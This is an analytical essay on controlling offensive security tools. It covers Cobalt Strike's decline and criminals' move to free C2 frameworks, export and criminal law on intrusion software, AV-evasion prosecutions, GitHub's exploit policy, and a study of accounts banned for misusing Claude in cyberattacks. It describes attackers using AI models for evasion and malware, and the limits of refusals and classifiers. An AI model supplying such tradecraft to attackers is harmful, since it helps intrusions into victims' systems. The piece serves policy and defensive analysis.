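In March 2025, Fortra's *Update stopping cybercriminals from abusing Cobalt Strike* announced that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. Fortra and its partners had seized more than 200 domains. They had also cut the average time a malicious server stayed up after being spotted to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Fortra does not give the starting number or explain how it counted, and it has a commercial interest in a good result.

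Other companies' figures provide a partial check. Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) and Recorded Future count servers that run offensive security tools. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) counts the servers that criminals use to control infected machines, and Mandiant ranks the malware it finds in its investigations.

| Who counted | Periods compared | Cobalt Strike | Sliver, a free alternative |
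|---|---|---|---|
| Bridewell | 2024 and 2025 | 42% of offensive tools, then 38.4% | About 15%, then 23.2% |
| Recorded Future | 2024 and 2025 | About two-thirds of offensive-tool servers, then just over half | Behind Metasploit, which had more than 10% in 2025 |
| Spamhaus | Second half of 2025 and first half of 2026 | 3,451 servers, then 1,110 | 1,904 servers, then 3,008 |
| Mandiant | The five years to 2024, and 2025 | Most frequently seen malware, then fourth | Neither first nor second in 2025 |

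All four show Cobalt Strike declining, but the timing doesn't fit Fortra's announcement well. If four-fifths of the unauthorised copies had gone by March 2025, we would expect the 2024 figures to have collapsed. But Recorded Future still attributed about two-thirds of that year's servers to Cobalt Strike, and it topped Spamhaus' list until the end of 2025.

Several things could reconcile these figures. Licensed red teams also run Cobalt Strike servers, and someone scanning the internet can't always tell a tester's server from a criminal's. Recorded Future believes that most of the tools it tracks have both kinds of user. A product's share can also hold up while its numbers fall, if its rivals are shrinking too. Or its share can drop because more rivals have been added to the count. Recorded Future says these additions explain part of the fall it recorded for 2025.

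Bridewell's numbers need particular care because its report gives two counts for Cobalt Strike that can't be measures of the same thing. One is more than 6,000 internet addresses in 2025. The other is 3,944 instances, which the report describes as a fall of at least a third from the year before.

Mandiant's ranking is the best guide to real attacks because it is based on break-ins rather than scans. But it shows only relative frequency, so Cobalt Strike could have lost its place because something else became more common. Later in 2026, Recorded Future still listed Cobalt Strike's Beacon among the malware most often associated with what attackers do after they exploit a vulnerability.

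Takedowns are also limited because servers are cheap to replace. Operation Morpheus took 593 addresses offline, but a year later Spamhaus counted 3,451 servers in six months. Censys' *2025 State of the Internet Report* (2025) found that Cobalt Strike servers stay up for much less time than those of Viper, another C2 tool. This could be because takedowns are faster or because operators move before anyone finds them. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025), which covers malicious servers in general, says that police action often had only a temporary effect.

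### The move to free frameworks

Sliver does much the same job as Cobalt Strike, and anyone can download it. The same is true of Mythic and of Havoc, which a private individual promotes on GitHub. All three are meant for security testers. Mythic made up 5.0% and Havoc 4.7% of the offensive tools Bridewell tracked in 2025, far behind Sliver.

Criminals also use these tools. In 2025, Bridewell saw the ransomware groups Nitrogen and HellCat using Sliver, and Akira, Fog and BlackBasta using a newer framework called AdaptixC2. Bridewell only began tracking AdaptixC2 partway through the year, but in each month from October to December it counted more of it than of either Havoc or Brute Ratel.

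The Spamhaus figures suggest that a switch to other tools explains at most part of Cobalt Strike's decline. Cobalt Strike lost 2,341 servers between the two half-years, while Sliver gained 1,104, fewer than half as many, and Havoc lost 158. The penetration-testing frameworks in Spamhaus' top 20 fell from 5,870 servers to 4,577. But criminal C2 servers of all kinds fell by 30% in the same period, so the frameworks' share of the top 20 rose from 33.7% to 38.6%.

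Spamhaus leaves open whether disruption, a change of tactics by attackers or both caused Cobalt Strike's collapse. Attackers may also have dropped Beacon because defenders had spent years learning to recognise it, regardless of any police action. Spamhaus had already reported big increases for Sliver and Havoc in the first half of 2025, before Cobalt Strike collapsed. Nobody has followed individual attackers from one tool to the next.

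The comparison between Cobalt Strike and Sliver is a poorly controlled natural experiment. Cobalt Strike had vetting and, later, a campaign against pirated copies. Sliver had neither, but it was also newer and free. The figures are consistent with controls having made Cobalt Strike less attractive to criminals, but they don't support the idea that controls on a single product can keep criminals from getting C2 tools.

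### Should anyone publish these tools?

Security professionals have argued for years about whether offensive tools should be published. Virus Bulletin's *VB2020 presentation & paper* (2020) sums up the two positions. Critics think publishing them is irresponsible because it lets attackers rely on others to develop tools and techniques. Supporters reply that new researchers learn from these tools and that defenders use them to prepare for new techniques and probe their own systems.

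Unlike vetting, free publication gives small testing firms, students and the companies that write detection rules the same tool as a bank's red team. But attackers can use a new tool the day it appears, while most defenders are protected only after a vendor has studied it and sent out an update.

Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, wrote in *The OST map* (OST stands for offensive security tool) that little research supported either argument in the dispute. He set out to record which public tools attackers had reused. He looked for 129 open-source projects in malware samples and in published accounts of attacks (Information Security Buzz, 2020). For the samples, he searched Intezer's malware database for patterns from the tools' code (Litvak, 2020, *VB2020*).

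He found that all kinds of attackers reuse public code and tend to choose the same code. Intezer's *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware* reports that many of them rely on a few public libraries to place code in the memory of a running program. One library appeared in the tools of five groups, including North Korea's Lazarus and the criminals behind Trickbot.

This supports the critics' claim that attackers save themselves work, but it does not show that any of them would have failed without the library. Lazarus in particular would probably have managed. The method can't detect attackers who wrote everything themselves, and the map doesn't record what defenders gained.

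Litvak did find one benefit that neither side had emphasised, which is that a defender who can recognise a piece of code can recognise every attacker who copies it. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* reports that Intezer found many almost undetected samples of Lazarus tools by searching for software that used one public library. Litvak argued that code is harder for attackers to disguise than the text that simpler detection rules look for.

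Publishing red-team tools helps attackers build tools, but it also makes attackers who use the published ones easier to find. Which effect is larger probably depends on the attacker. A beginner who downloads Sliver and runs it unchanged gains a capability but is fairly easy to catch, while a skilled group that takes one component and rewrites the rest gains less and is harder to catch.

### Remote support software as C2

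Attackers can also work without attack tools. IT departments use remote-management software to see employees' screens, move files and run programs from a distance. An intruder who installs such software on a victim's computer has most of what a C2 system provides.

Spamhaus includes one of these products, NetSupport Manager, in its top 20 for the first half of 2026, with 65 servers. Attackers often use fake browser updates to get people to install it, and security products may ignore it because the software is genuine. Recorded Future (2025) reports that ransomware groups used AnyDesk, another remote-access program, to keep access to victims' machines.

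Sixty-five servers is about half a percent of the total for the top 20, but the count may understate the misuse of remote-access products. If a product's maker runs the servers its customers connect through, an attacker who misuses the product doesn't need a server that Spamhaus could count.

A ban on writing C2 code would not affect attackers who use remote support software, since they don't need any written. A model could not easily refuse to help them either, because a request for help installing such software on office computers is very ordinary, and a thief would phrase it the same way as a technician. The useful defence is on the victim's side. Mandiant recommends that organisations approve a fixed set of tools in advance, so that their staff can quickly spot anything else.

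### AI-driven frameworks

Since 2025, some red-team tools have included AI agents that choose and run other tools. Hexstrike-AI is an early example. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation* reports that its agents operate more than 150 security tools for jobs such as finding vulnerabilities and automating bug bounty work. A user can give a vague order to exploit a certain product, and the framework turns it into a sequence of technical steps that can include scanning, exploitation, persistence and data theft.

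In September 2025, Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* reported that attackers were trying to use Hexstrike-AI within hours of its release to exploit three flaws in Citrix NetScaler, which companies use to manage network traffic. The flaws had become public the week before. The attackers claimed that Hexstrike-AI made exploitation much faster.

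The evidence for this was thin. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* reports that a Check Point director had posted screenshots of dark-web messages in which alleged attackers discussed the tool. People on criminal forums have reasons to boast, and none of the messages confirms a victim. The episode is good evidence that criminals take an immediate interest in a new red-team tool, but only weak evidence of how much they gained from this one.

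Broader reports on 2025 describe AI's effect as modest. Mandiant says that attackers used AI to be more productive at reconnaissance, deceiving people and developing malware, and that its own red teams had begun to use AI-driven techniques. Bridewell calls generative AI a "force multiplier" and not a replacement for existing methods. In March 2026, Recorded Future expected attackers to use AI increasingly to evade detection and keep their servers running, but it had not yet seen this widely in the infrastructure it tracks. The models that now complete most requests for exploits when nothing blocks them came out after 2025, so the effect may be larger by now.

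### What a ban would change

If every AI developer refused all help with tradecraft, red teams would still have Cobalt Strike, and criminals would still have Sliver, pirated copies of Cobalt Strike and remote support software. For ordinary C2 and persistence, the ban would make little difference, except that students and testers who want help with a basic version would lose time.

AI assistance would matter more for code that security products have never seen. Public tools are poor at evading detection because defenders learn to recognise them. A model that wrote a new C2 program for each attacker, or rewrote an old one until security products no longer recognised it, would remove the weakness that Litvak's method relies on. It would also remove the shared platform that made Cobalt Strike a convenient target for a court order. This seems a better reason to refuse help with evasion than the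 general harmfulness of tradecraft, and it applies even though free tools are widely available.

Unfortunately, red teams want unfamiliar code for the same reason attackers do. A client whose antivirus already stops Beacon and Sliver needs to know whether it would stop something else. Without exceptions, the ban would therefore most hinder the one kind of test for which red teams need evasion. Skilled teams would still write the code themselves, but smaller ones would run the familiar tools, and their clients would learn less.

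Verified access to a hosted AI model is easier to control than a Cobalt Strike licence. Fortra vets its customers, but they receive a program that runs on their own computers, and criminals have obtained cracked copies. Fortra then depends on courts, police forces and hosting companies to take down the illegal servers. Users of a hosted model receive only its answers, and the developer can close an account as soon as it notices a problem. Criminal use of Cobalt Strike is therefore weaker evidence against making exceptions for verified users than it might seem.

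A tool that a verified tester writes with a model's help can still leak. If no antivirus recognises the tool and someone steals it, the model's provider can't control who uses it, just as a vendor can't control a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike. The damage should be smaller, because a single custom tool has no training videos or regular updates, and it loses much of its value once defenders have a sample. An open-weight model resembles Sliver more than Cobalt Strike, because there is no account to close.

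The functions that red teams buy give some idea of what an exception should cover. C2 and persistence are central to Cobalt Strike, which testers have used since 2012, so Anthropic's decision to keep C2 blocked even for verified testers until at least September 2026 denied them help with something they could already buy. Evasion is the function that most needs a check on the user. Companies that write detection rules should qualify as well as those that carry out tests, or developers will repeat the restriction that vendors complained about. Nothing in Cobalt Strike's history suggests that the exception needs to cover self-propagation, because its operators choose each machine themselves.

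## Whether law and code-hosting rules have managed to define the line

Fortra can choose its customers without defining exactly what an attack tool is, but a government that wants to license exports of such tools, or imprison people for making them, has to write a definition. Diplomats, legislators and the code-hosting site GitHub have all tried to write one, and prosecutors have had to persuade judges and juries that particular tools were criminal. Their experience helps show how far a tool can be classified from its code alone.

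### Wassenaar's definition of intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement through which the United States and some 40 other countries coordinate their export controls. In December 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software", hoping to keep surveillance products away from repressive governments. Just Security gives the example of FinFisher, spyware that its maker marketed to secret police agencies.

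A program has to meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. Its makers must have specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus, or to defeat "protective countermeasures". It must also extract data, alter data, or change a program's "standard execution path" so that the program runs instructions from outside.

The first condition groups defence evasion with defeating protective countermeasures, which most exploits do. These countermeasures include address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which loads the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory so that an attacker can't easily find them. A current exploit often has to get past such defences to work at all, even if it makes no attempt to hide from antivirus. The definition therefore covers many exploits as well as concealed malware. A developer who wanted to allow exploits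 but refuse evasion would have to keep the words about monitoring tools and drop the ones about countermeasures.

Wassenaar's members controlled systems and software for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software, along with the technology, or technical knowledge, for developing intrusion software. They did not control intrusion software itself, apparently because a control on exploits and malware would have stopped researchers from exchanging them. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* explains that wording broad enough to cover a surveillance product and its variants may also cover things nobody meant to include.

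On paper, this came close to a rule that allows exploits but stops at command and control. A company could export an exploit without a licence but would need one for the platform that directed the infected machines. The distinction was weaker than it looked, because the word "generation" also covered tools that produce exploits, and the control on technology covered knowledge of how to write them.

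### Ordinary software that fits the description

Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, became a persistent critic of the definition. In July 2014, Bratus, Locasto and Shubina argued that it described basic methods of software engineering. Their main example is Detours, a Microsoft programming library that changes another program's path of execution by intercepting its functions and diverting them to new code. Developers use it for debugging and adding security patches, and malware authors use the same technique to attach their own code to someone else's program.

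Microsoft did not create Detours to avoid detection, so a defender of the text could say that Detours fails the first condition. Bratus and colleagues argue that this condition is vague too. Administrators patch some servers while they are running because those servers cannot be interrupted. The patching program has to find code that ASLR has put in an unpredictable place in memory, and doing so literally defeats a protective countermeasure. Software that frees an iPhone from its manufacturer's restrictions also defeats one. These examples are more convincing than Detours, although a court might decide that nobody "specially designed" a patching program to defeat anything.

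The definition exempts debuggers and a few other products by name. According to Bratus and colleagues, these exemptions help less than they seem to, because progress usually comes through individual components. A module that redirects a program is exempt as part of a debugger, but its status is unclear if the developer releases it separately.

Bratus and colleagues also objected to the control on tools that generate intrusion software, because they feared it would hold back research on programs that find a flaw and write an exploit for it automatically. These programs were meant to help a software maker with thousands of bugs decide which to fix first. AI models can now find flaws and write exploits too. A general-purpose model is presumably not "specially designed" to generate intrusion software, but a version trained to write exploits might be.

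In *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (2015), Bratus argued that the phrase "standard execution path" made the definition depend on the intent of whoever wrote the vulnerable program. The drafters had wanted a purely technical definition that would spare officials from judging anyone's intent. He reasoned that code has no standard path apart from what its programmers meant it to do, and nobody can reliably work that out from the code. Attackers may use a feature that programmers added deliberately and later forgot. In some cases, developers announced more than 20 years later that they had not meant the feature to work that way.

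Deciding what counts as standard execution is difficult for new flaws but easier for known ones, because a company that issues a patch has made clear what it did not intend. An AI model can therefore recognise a request for an exploit for a catalogued vulnerability without a theory of standard execution.

Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, which they defined as software designed to send out data it did not create, unless the data's creator, a user or an administrator had given informed permission. They reasoned that surveillance requires data to leave the computer, whereas plenty of harmless software changes how other programs run. Permission would have to come through an interface that explains what data will go where, so someone could at least check whether a program has such an interface.

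That is an improvement for spyware, but it might not suit red teams. A client usually consents by contract, and the covert tool used in the exercise shows the client's employees no such interface. The proposal might therefore cover an authorised test. It would also miss ransomware that encrypts files without sending any out. That omission was reasonable for a control aimed at surveillance but would be a serious gap in a general rule about malware.

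### The 2017 amendments and the US rule

On 20 May 2015, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers these controls, proposed a rule to apply them. The Bureau's *Information Security Controls* (2021) summarises the almost 300 comments it received on the proposal. Many commenters said that the entries were too broad, that licences would burden legitimate business, and that the control on technology could cripple research. In Engadget's *Weaponizing code* (2015), Bratus said that "exploits are proofs of vulnerabilities" and that without them he and his colleagues could not claim that a flaw existed.

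The United States dropped the proposal and renegotiated the text in 2016 and 2017. The Wassenaar Arrangement published the results in December 2017. They included three significant changes:

- The controls now applied to "command and control" of intrusion software, which replaced the broader wording about operating and communicating with it.
- The control on technology no longer applied to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.
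- The control on software no longer applied to products limited to basic updates, provided that the owner or administrator authorised the update and it did not install intrusion software.

The first change moved the controls closer to drawing the line at tradecraft. The other two depend on matters outside the code. The US version defines vulnerability disclosure as reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. An explanation of how to exploit a flaw is therefore exempt if a researcher sends it to the software's maker, but the same explanation may be controlled if the researcher sells it to a foreign broker.

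Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* treats the exemptions as a partial success for the United States after years of debate. But the members kept the definition of intrusion software, so Bratus's criticism of it still applied. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) reviewed the debate and still found many ambiguities in attempts to define cyber weapons.

The Bureau issued an interim rule on 21 October 2021 and planned to apply it from 19 January 2022. According to Mayer Brown's *BIS Revises Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Used for Malicious Cyber Activity* (2022), the rule took effect on 7 March 2022, and the final version followed on 26 May. American exporters came under the controls more than eight years after Wassenaar's members first agreed on them.

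By then, the rule depended heavily on who the customer was and whether the use was authorised. A licence exception lets companies export the controlled items to most destinations. It does not normally cover government customers in a long list of countries, or private customers in a shorter list, although banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of American companies get better treatment. It also does not cover an exporter who knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a system without authorisation from its owner, operator or administrator. The final version added a similar restriction to a separate exception for encryption products.

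The rule does not cover software published in the public domain, as the export regulations define it, so most free red-team tools are exempt, whatever they do. The Bureau expected the rule to produce only 170 extra licence applications a year. It attributed 50 of these to the new entries for intrusion software, a number it estimated from general figures for technology trade because it had no data on such exports. A control this narrow is tolerable for researchers, but it does little to stop an attacker who can download a published tool.

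### Laws that depend on intent

Criminal law has mostly taken a different approach, based on what a program was designed for and what the person making or supplying it intends. The Convention on Cybercrime (Council of Europe, 2001) opened for signature in Budapest on 23 November 2001. Article 6 requires countries to criminalise producing, selling or distributing a device, including a program, if it was designed or adapted "primarily" for offences such as illegal access and the person who makes or supplies it intends it to be used for such an offence. The article does not require liability for authorised testing or protection of a computer system.

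Article 6 does not distinguish between exploits and tradecraft, and it treats a stolen password much like a program. It does not cover an exploit that a tester writes to check a patch or an evasion tool that a red team writes for a client.

The United Kingdom left out the condition about design. Section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, added by the *Police and Justice Act 2006*, applies to "any article" and originally created three offences with a maximum sentence of two years. It is an offence to make, adapt or supply an article intending it to help commit computer crime, or to obtain one in order to supply it for that purpose. Parliament later extended the section to people who obtain an article for their own criminal use.

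The remaining offence worried security professionals. A person commits it by supplying an article they believe is "likely" to be used for computer crime, even if they don't want it to be. Anyone who publishes a popular penetration-testing tool could reasonably expect some criminals to download it. According to Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008), some commentators thought the wording could even cover web browsers, since a browser is enough to get into a badly protected machine.

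After lobbying by the industry, prosecutors received guidance that was narrower than the statute. To prosecute a tool's author, they should be able to show that the author had developed it primarily, deliberately and solely for computer crime. Computer Crime Research Center's *UK prepares prosecutors for amended computer crime law* lists other things they were to consider:

- whether the author gave the tool to a closed, vetted group of security professionals or posted it openly
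- whether it has a legitimate purpose
- whether many people have installed it
- whether someone sells it commercially.

These factors can conflict. Cobalt Strike does well on all of them, while Sliver has a legitimate purpose and many users, but anyone can download it. None of the factors depends on whether a tool exploits a flaw or hides from antivirus. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance on cybercrime still warns prosecutors that some programs have both legitimate and criminal uses.

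Guidance of this sort protects toolmakers only as long as prosecutors follow it. The statute still covers someone who supplies a tool while merely believing that criminals are likely to use it, so British researchers cannot rely on the Act for certainty.

### Scan4You and AVCheck

American prosecutors have brought cases centered on evading detection. Scan4You was an online service that let hackers check whether antivirus products would detect their malware. It did not attack anyone or alter the malware. Trend Micro, a security company that passed findings to the FBI, reports that Scan4You went offline in May 2017 after the two main suspects, Ruslans Bondars and Jurijs Martisevs, were arrested in Latvia.

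In May 2018, a jury convicted Bondars, the operator of the counter antivirus service Scan4you, after a five-day trial. The charges included conspiracy to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He received a 14-year prison sentence, according to the US Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service "Scan4you" Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*.

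Checking a file against many antivirus products is an ordinary service, so prosecutors needed evidence of how Scan4You differed. The US Department of Justice pointed to its terms, under which Scan4You let users upload files anonymously and promised not to share anything. Legitimate scanners share information about uploaded files with antivirus companies and tell their users so. With Scan4You, a malware author could keep changing a program until nothing detected it, without alerting those companies.

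This distinction is useful because it depends on what defenders learn, which an investigator can check, rather than on how the scanner works. But secrecy alone can't separate criminals from red teams, because a tester preparing an unannounced exercise also has a reason to keep a new tool from antivirus companies until the exercise is over. Prosecutors relied partly on the service's promise of secrecy, but they also had to tie the service to a criminal conspiracy.

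AVCheck offered a similar service. On 27 May 2025, American authorities working with Dutch and Finnish partners seized its domain, three other domains and a server. CyberScoop (2025) reports that officials announced the operation two days later. The three other domains offered crypting, which the US Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* defines as using software to make malware hard for antivirus programs to detect. The Hacker News (2025) reports that France, Germany, Denmark, Portugal and Ukraine also took part.

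The Department's definition of crypting already includes the word "malware". Without that word, it would also cover the scrambling that software companies use to deter copying, so investigators had to show what customers were using the service for. Bitdefender reports that investigators made undercover purchases to confirm its purpose. The Department also said investigators had linked the services to known ransomware groups.

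AVCheck is weaker evidence than Scan4You of where the law draws the line. American authorities can get a seizure warrant by showing probable cause, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The seizure shows what persuaded investigators to act, but no jury had to decide whether the service was criminal.

### NanoCore and a licensing program

NanoCore was a remote-access program that could steal passwords, emails and messages, and secretly switch on a webcam. Such software can have more innocent uses, such as letting parents monitor what their children do online (The Hacker News, 2017). But NanoCore's developer, Taylor Huddleston, marketed it on hacking forums, according to his plea agreement.

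Huddleston pleaded guilty on 25 July 2017 to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, and a judge later sentenced him to 33 months in prison, as Dark Reading's *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* and the US Department of Justice report. In one press release, the Department says that criminals used NanoCore to infect, or try to infect, over 100,000 computers, but in another it says tens of thousands.

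The webcam feature made an innocent explanation harder to believe, because an IT department repairing an employee's laptop has no need to film the employee secretly. A suspicious feature was not enough to prove aiding and abetting, but Huddleston also admitted that he intended his products to be used maliciously. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether covert control and advertising on hacking forums would have been enough without that admission.

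Huddleston's other product, Net Seal, was a licensing system, which restricts a program to people who have paid for it. He used it to help Zachary Shames distribute malware to 3,000 people, who infected 16,000 computers. Net Seal contained no exploit and none of the functions of operational tradecraft, so a rule based on what code does would have allowed it. It was still part of the case against Huddleston because he knew whom he was helping.

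### GitHub's rule against live attacks

GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, hosts a large share of the world's published code, including many exploits. In early 2021, a researcher named Jang uploaded an exploit for flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server that many companies run. GitHub removed the exploit for violating its policies. Vumetric's *GitHub's new policies allow removal of PoC exploits used in attacks* (2021) reports that security researchers immediately objected because they thought GitHub was policing legitimate research only when it affected a Microsoft product.

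GitHub proposed policy changes in April in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021). It said it wanted to clarify how it responds to abuse reports and decides whether to restrict a project. It announced the final policy on 4 June in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021).

GitHub's policy allows research into vulnerabilities, malware and exploits, even when the results are dual use. The Hacker News (2021) quotes GitHub's promise to "assume positive intention" behind such projects. GitHub's current text bars using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as by delivering malicious programs to victims or managing C2 servers. A programmer may therefore publish the source code of a C2 system but may not use GitHub to run one against a victim.

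This is perhaps the clearest of these rules, and it treats exploits and tradecraft alike. GitHub can apply it because it hosts the material and can investigate reports of attacks that use it. But the policy makes an exception for dual-use code that attackers are abusing widely. Techzine explains that GitHub may then restrict access as a last resort, for example by making people sign in, and may remove the content if that isn't possible. Attackers were exploiting Exchange servers on a large scale when Jang uploaded his code, so the new policy might not have protected it.

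GitHub can assume good intentions partly because it can restrict a published exploit that starts to cause damage and tell the project's owner why. Anyone who has already downloaded the code keeps it, but later visitors can't get it. Defenders can also read whatever is public on the site. An AI developer has neither advantage once its model has given an exploit to one user.

### Which tests work in a conversation

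Most of the tests in these rules and cases require information that an AI model answering a single request does not have. The model has only the user's words, any code or files the user supplies, and perhaps the ability to search the web.

| Test | Where it comes from | What a conversation can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Functions of the code | Wassenaar's definition and controls | Usually enough to decide |
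| Main purpose of the design | Budapest Convention | Sometimes a good deal, if a function has few honest uses |
| Intent, or belief about likely use | Section 3A, the NanoCore plea | What the user admits |
| Permission from the system's owner | US licence exception | The user's word, or a document that could be forged |
| Customers and marketing | UK guidance, NanoCore, AVCheck | Little, unless the user also wants help with sales |
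| Whether defenders find out | Disclosure exemption, Scan4You | What the user says will happen |
| Direct support for a live attack | GitHub's policy | Possibly that attackers are using a flaw, but seldom whether this user is one of them |

The functional test is the easiest for a model to apply, but Bratus showed that it is too broad when its terms are general. It works better with narrower terms. A model can recognise a request for code that switches on a stranger's webcam without its warning light, even without information about the user's intentions, and refusing would affect few honest users. It can't judge a request to scramble a program by function alone, because the purpose might be copy protection.

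The US licence exception suggests a partial solution for intent. An exporter must not go ahead with reason to know that the customer will attack without permission, but doesn't have to prove that every customer is honest. A model could follow a similar rule by refusing anyone who mentions a victim or a plan to advertise on a hacking forum, although a more careful criminal would leave those details out.

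The company that runs the model can find out more than the model can by using verified access, much as investigators looked at Scan4You's terms and Huddleston's marketing. Tests based on customers, permission and live attacks are therefore more practical as conditions for that access than as instructions for a model that has only one conversation to go on.

An AI developer can also accept a cruder definition than a legislature should. A toolmaker can go to prison under Section 3A, so vague wording threatens people who have done nothing wrong. When a model wrongly refuses a request, an honest tester loses some time, and perhaps a job if no other tool will do. This smaller harm is a reason to tolerate some wrongful refusals, though fewer for exploits than for self-propagating code.

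## Whether requests for tradecraft identify attackers

An AI developer rarely knows what a user intends, but it knows what the user has asked for. If most attackers ask for help with evasion and hardly any honest users do, the request is good evidence that the user is an attacker. The developer could then refuse the request or close the account without hurting many honest people.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analyses 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

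### How Anthropic studied the accounts

Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had found the accounts. Guru and colleagues chose these 832 from all those that Anthropic banned for such activity that year because they had enough detail to classify what each user had done. They are therefore not a random sample of the banned accounts.

They summarized each account's activity, picked out the techniques described in the summary and matched them to ATT&CK. This gave them 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics in version 18, in which Defense Evasion was still a single tactic. An observation links an account to a technique but does not show that the technique worked or that an attack followed.

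Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

- **Threat (up to 35 points):** how clear the user's intent was, how technically sophisticated they were, what other intelligence Anthropic had about them, and how they tried to avoid detection.
- **Vulnerability (up to 35 points):** how far the model could enable the harm, and whether the user worked through an interface that can automate actions.
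- **Impact (up to 30 points):** the actual or potential consequences of the model's involvement.

Claude graded technical sophistication from users' prompts and tool use, and Anthropic's safety classifiers supplied some of the impact scores. When Guru and colleagues removed Claude's grades to test how much they mattered, the ranking of the accounts barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is reassuring about Claude's grades, but it does not show that the score tracks harm to victims.

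The score measures how concerning a case is and is not meant to predict whether an attack will succeed. Guru and colleagues add its three parts because multiplying them would give zero whenever one was missing. Someone who built working malware with Claude would then score zero if investigators knew of no victim.

### What the banned users wanted

| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
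| Defence evasion of any kind | 84.4% |
| Malware development | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Obfuscation | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Impairing defences, such as disabling security software | 54.8% |
| Process injection, which runs malicious code inside a legitimate program | 30.3% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Evasion looks like a promising marker from these figures, since about five in six of the banned users wanted it. Few other techniques in the catalogue are nearly as common among them.

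The overall figure for evasion combines very different activities. Obfuscation appeared in 64.7% of accounts and impairing defences in 54.8%, but only 84.4% involved any evasion, so at least 35% involved both. A company that scrambles its product to deter copying has no reason to disable its customers' antivirus. A request for both may therefore be stronger evidence of malice than a request for either alone, though red teams might also want both.

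The study's headline findings do not include a figure for exploit development, so they cannot show that attackers ask for tradecraft more often than for exploits. Someone deciding whether to draw the line at exploits or at tradecraft would most want that comparison.

### Marking malice and marking danger

Guru and colleagues also looked at which activities were associated with a high risk score. Evasion was not one of them, since the highest-risk and lowest-risk users used Claude for it at roughly the same rate.

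Lateral movement was the strongest predictor of high risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Several other activities inside a victim's network, such as stealing stored passwords and logging in to other machines remotely, were three to five times more common among the highest-risk users than in the whole sample.

Part of this result may be circular. Guru and colleagues write that lateral movement is among the activities that "carry the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If that means lateral movement adds points to an account's score, accounts with it will score higher whatever else their owners did. When the researchers examined skill, they removed technical sophistication from the score to avoid a similar problem, but they do not describe doing the same for lateral movement. The finding is still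 plausible, because a person who needs help moving between a victim's computers has probably already broken into one.

Evasion could still separate attackers from honest users, even if it doesn't separate dangerous attackers from the rest. Gloves may help a police officer pick out a burglar in July, when nobody else is wearing them, but most burglars wear gloves, so they don't help anyone tell which burglar is armed. Guru and colleagues compared attackers only with one another, so their data are evidence about which attackers are dangerous but not about whether a user is malicious.

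An investigator with hundreds of suspicious accounts to review should probably start with those that involve lateral movement. But lateral movement may be a poor signal for a classifier that has to decide whether a stranger is an attacker, because testers do it routinely and the classifier should rely on requests that honest users seldom make.

Anthropic's categories for Fable 5 restrict evasion more than lateral movement, which seems the wrong order if they are meant to rank danger. The order makes more sense if the purpose is to separate work that needs a check on the user from work that Anthropic would rather not support at all. However, defenders regularly use evasion too, which weakens that explanation.

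### A shift towards work inside networks

During the year, the banned users' activity moved somewhat towards the later stages of an attack. Guru and colleagues compared the first six months with the second and found that use of Claude for account discovery (finding what user accounts exist on a compromised system) rose by 8.9%, and use for automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Use for phishing fell by 8.6%, and for developing malware and other capabilities by 12%.

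The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose much more, from 33% to 56%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) says this increase is consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous, and that less skilled people can now get a model to do work that once required expertise.

The changes in technique look too small to explain the whole rise. The median account involved 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic got better at spotting people who were already inside a victim's network, more of them would appear in the second half even if attackers had not changed. A selected subset of bans also can't show whether the total number of attackers grew.

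If the shift is real, both markers would become less useful. Attackers who already have malware and want help inside a network may not ask for obfuscation, and lateral movement will stop distinguishing the most dangerous users if everyone asks for it. Guru and colleagues expect lateral movement to lose its value in this way. They think how a user links an AI model to other tools will become a better sign of danger, and they point to the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which scored 100 with no more techniques than many medium-risk accounts.

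### What the 84.4% leaves out

The study included only accounts belonging to people Anthropic had already banned, so it cannot show how many legitimate users also ask for help with evasion.

Detection probably affected the 84.4% figure. If Anthropic's safeguards look for evasion, they will catch a larger share of the attackers who ask for it than of those who stick to ordinary programming questions. Choosing accounts with detailed records may have had a similar effect, because a user with a longer record has had more chances to ask for any particular thing. The true share among all attackers could well be lower.

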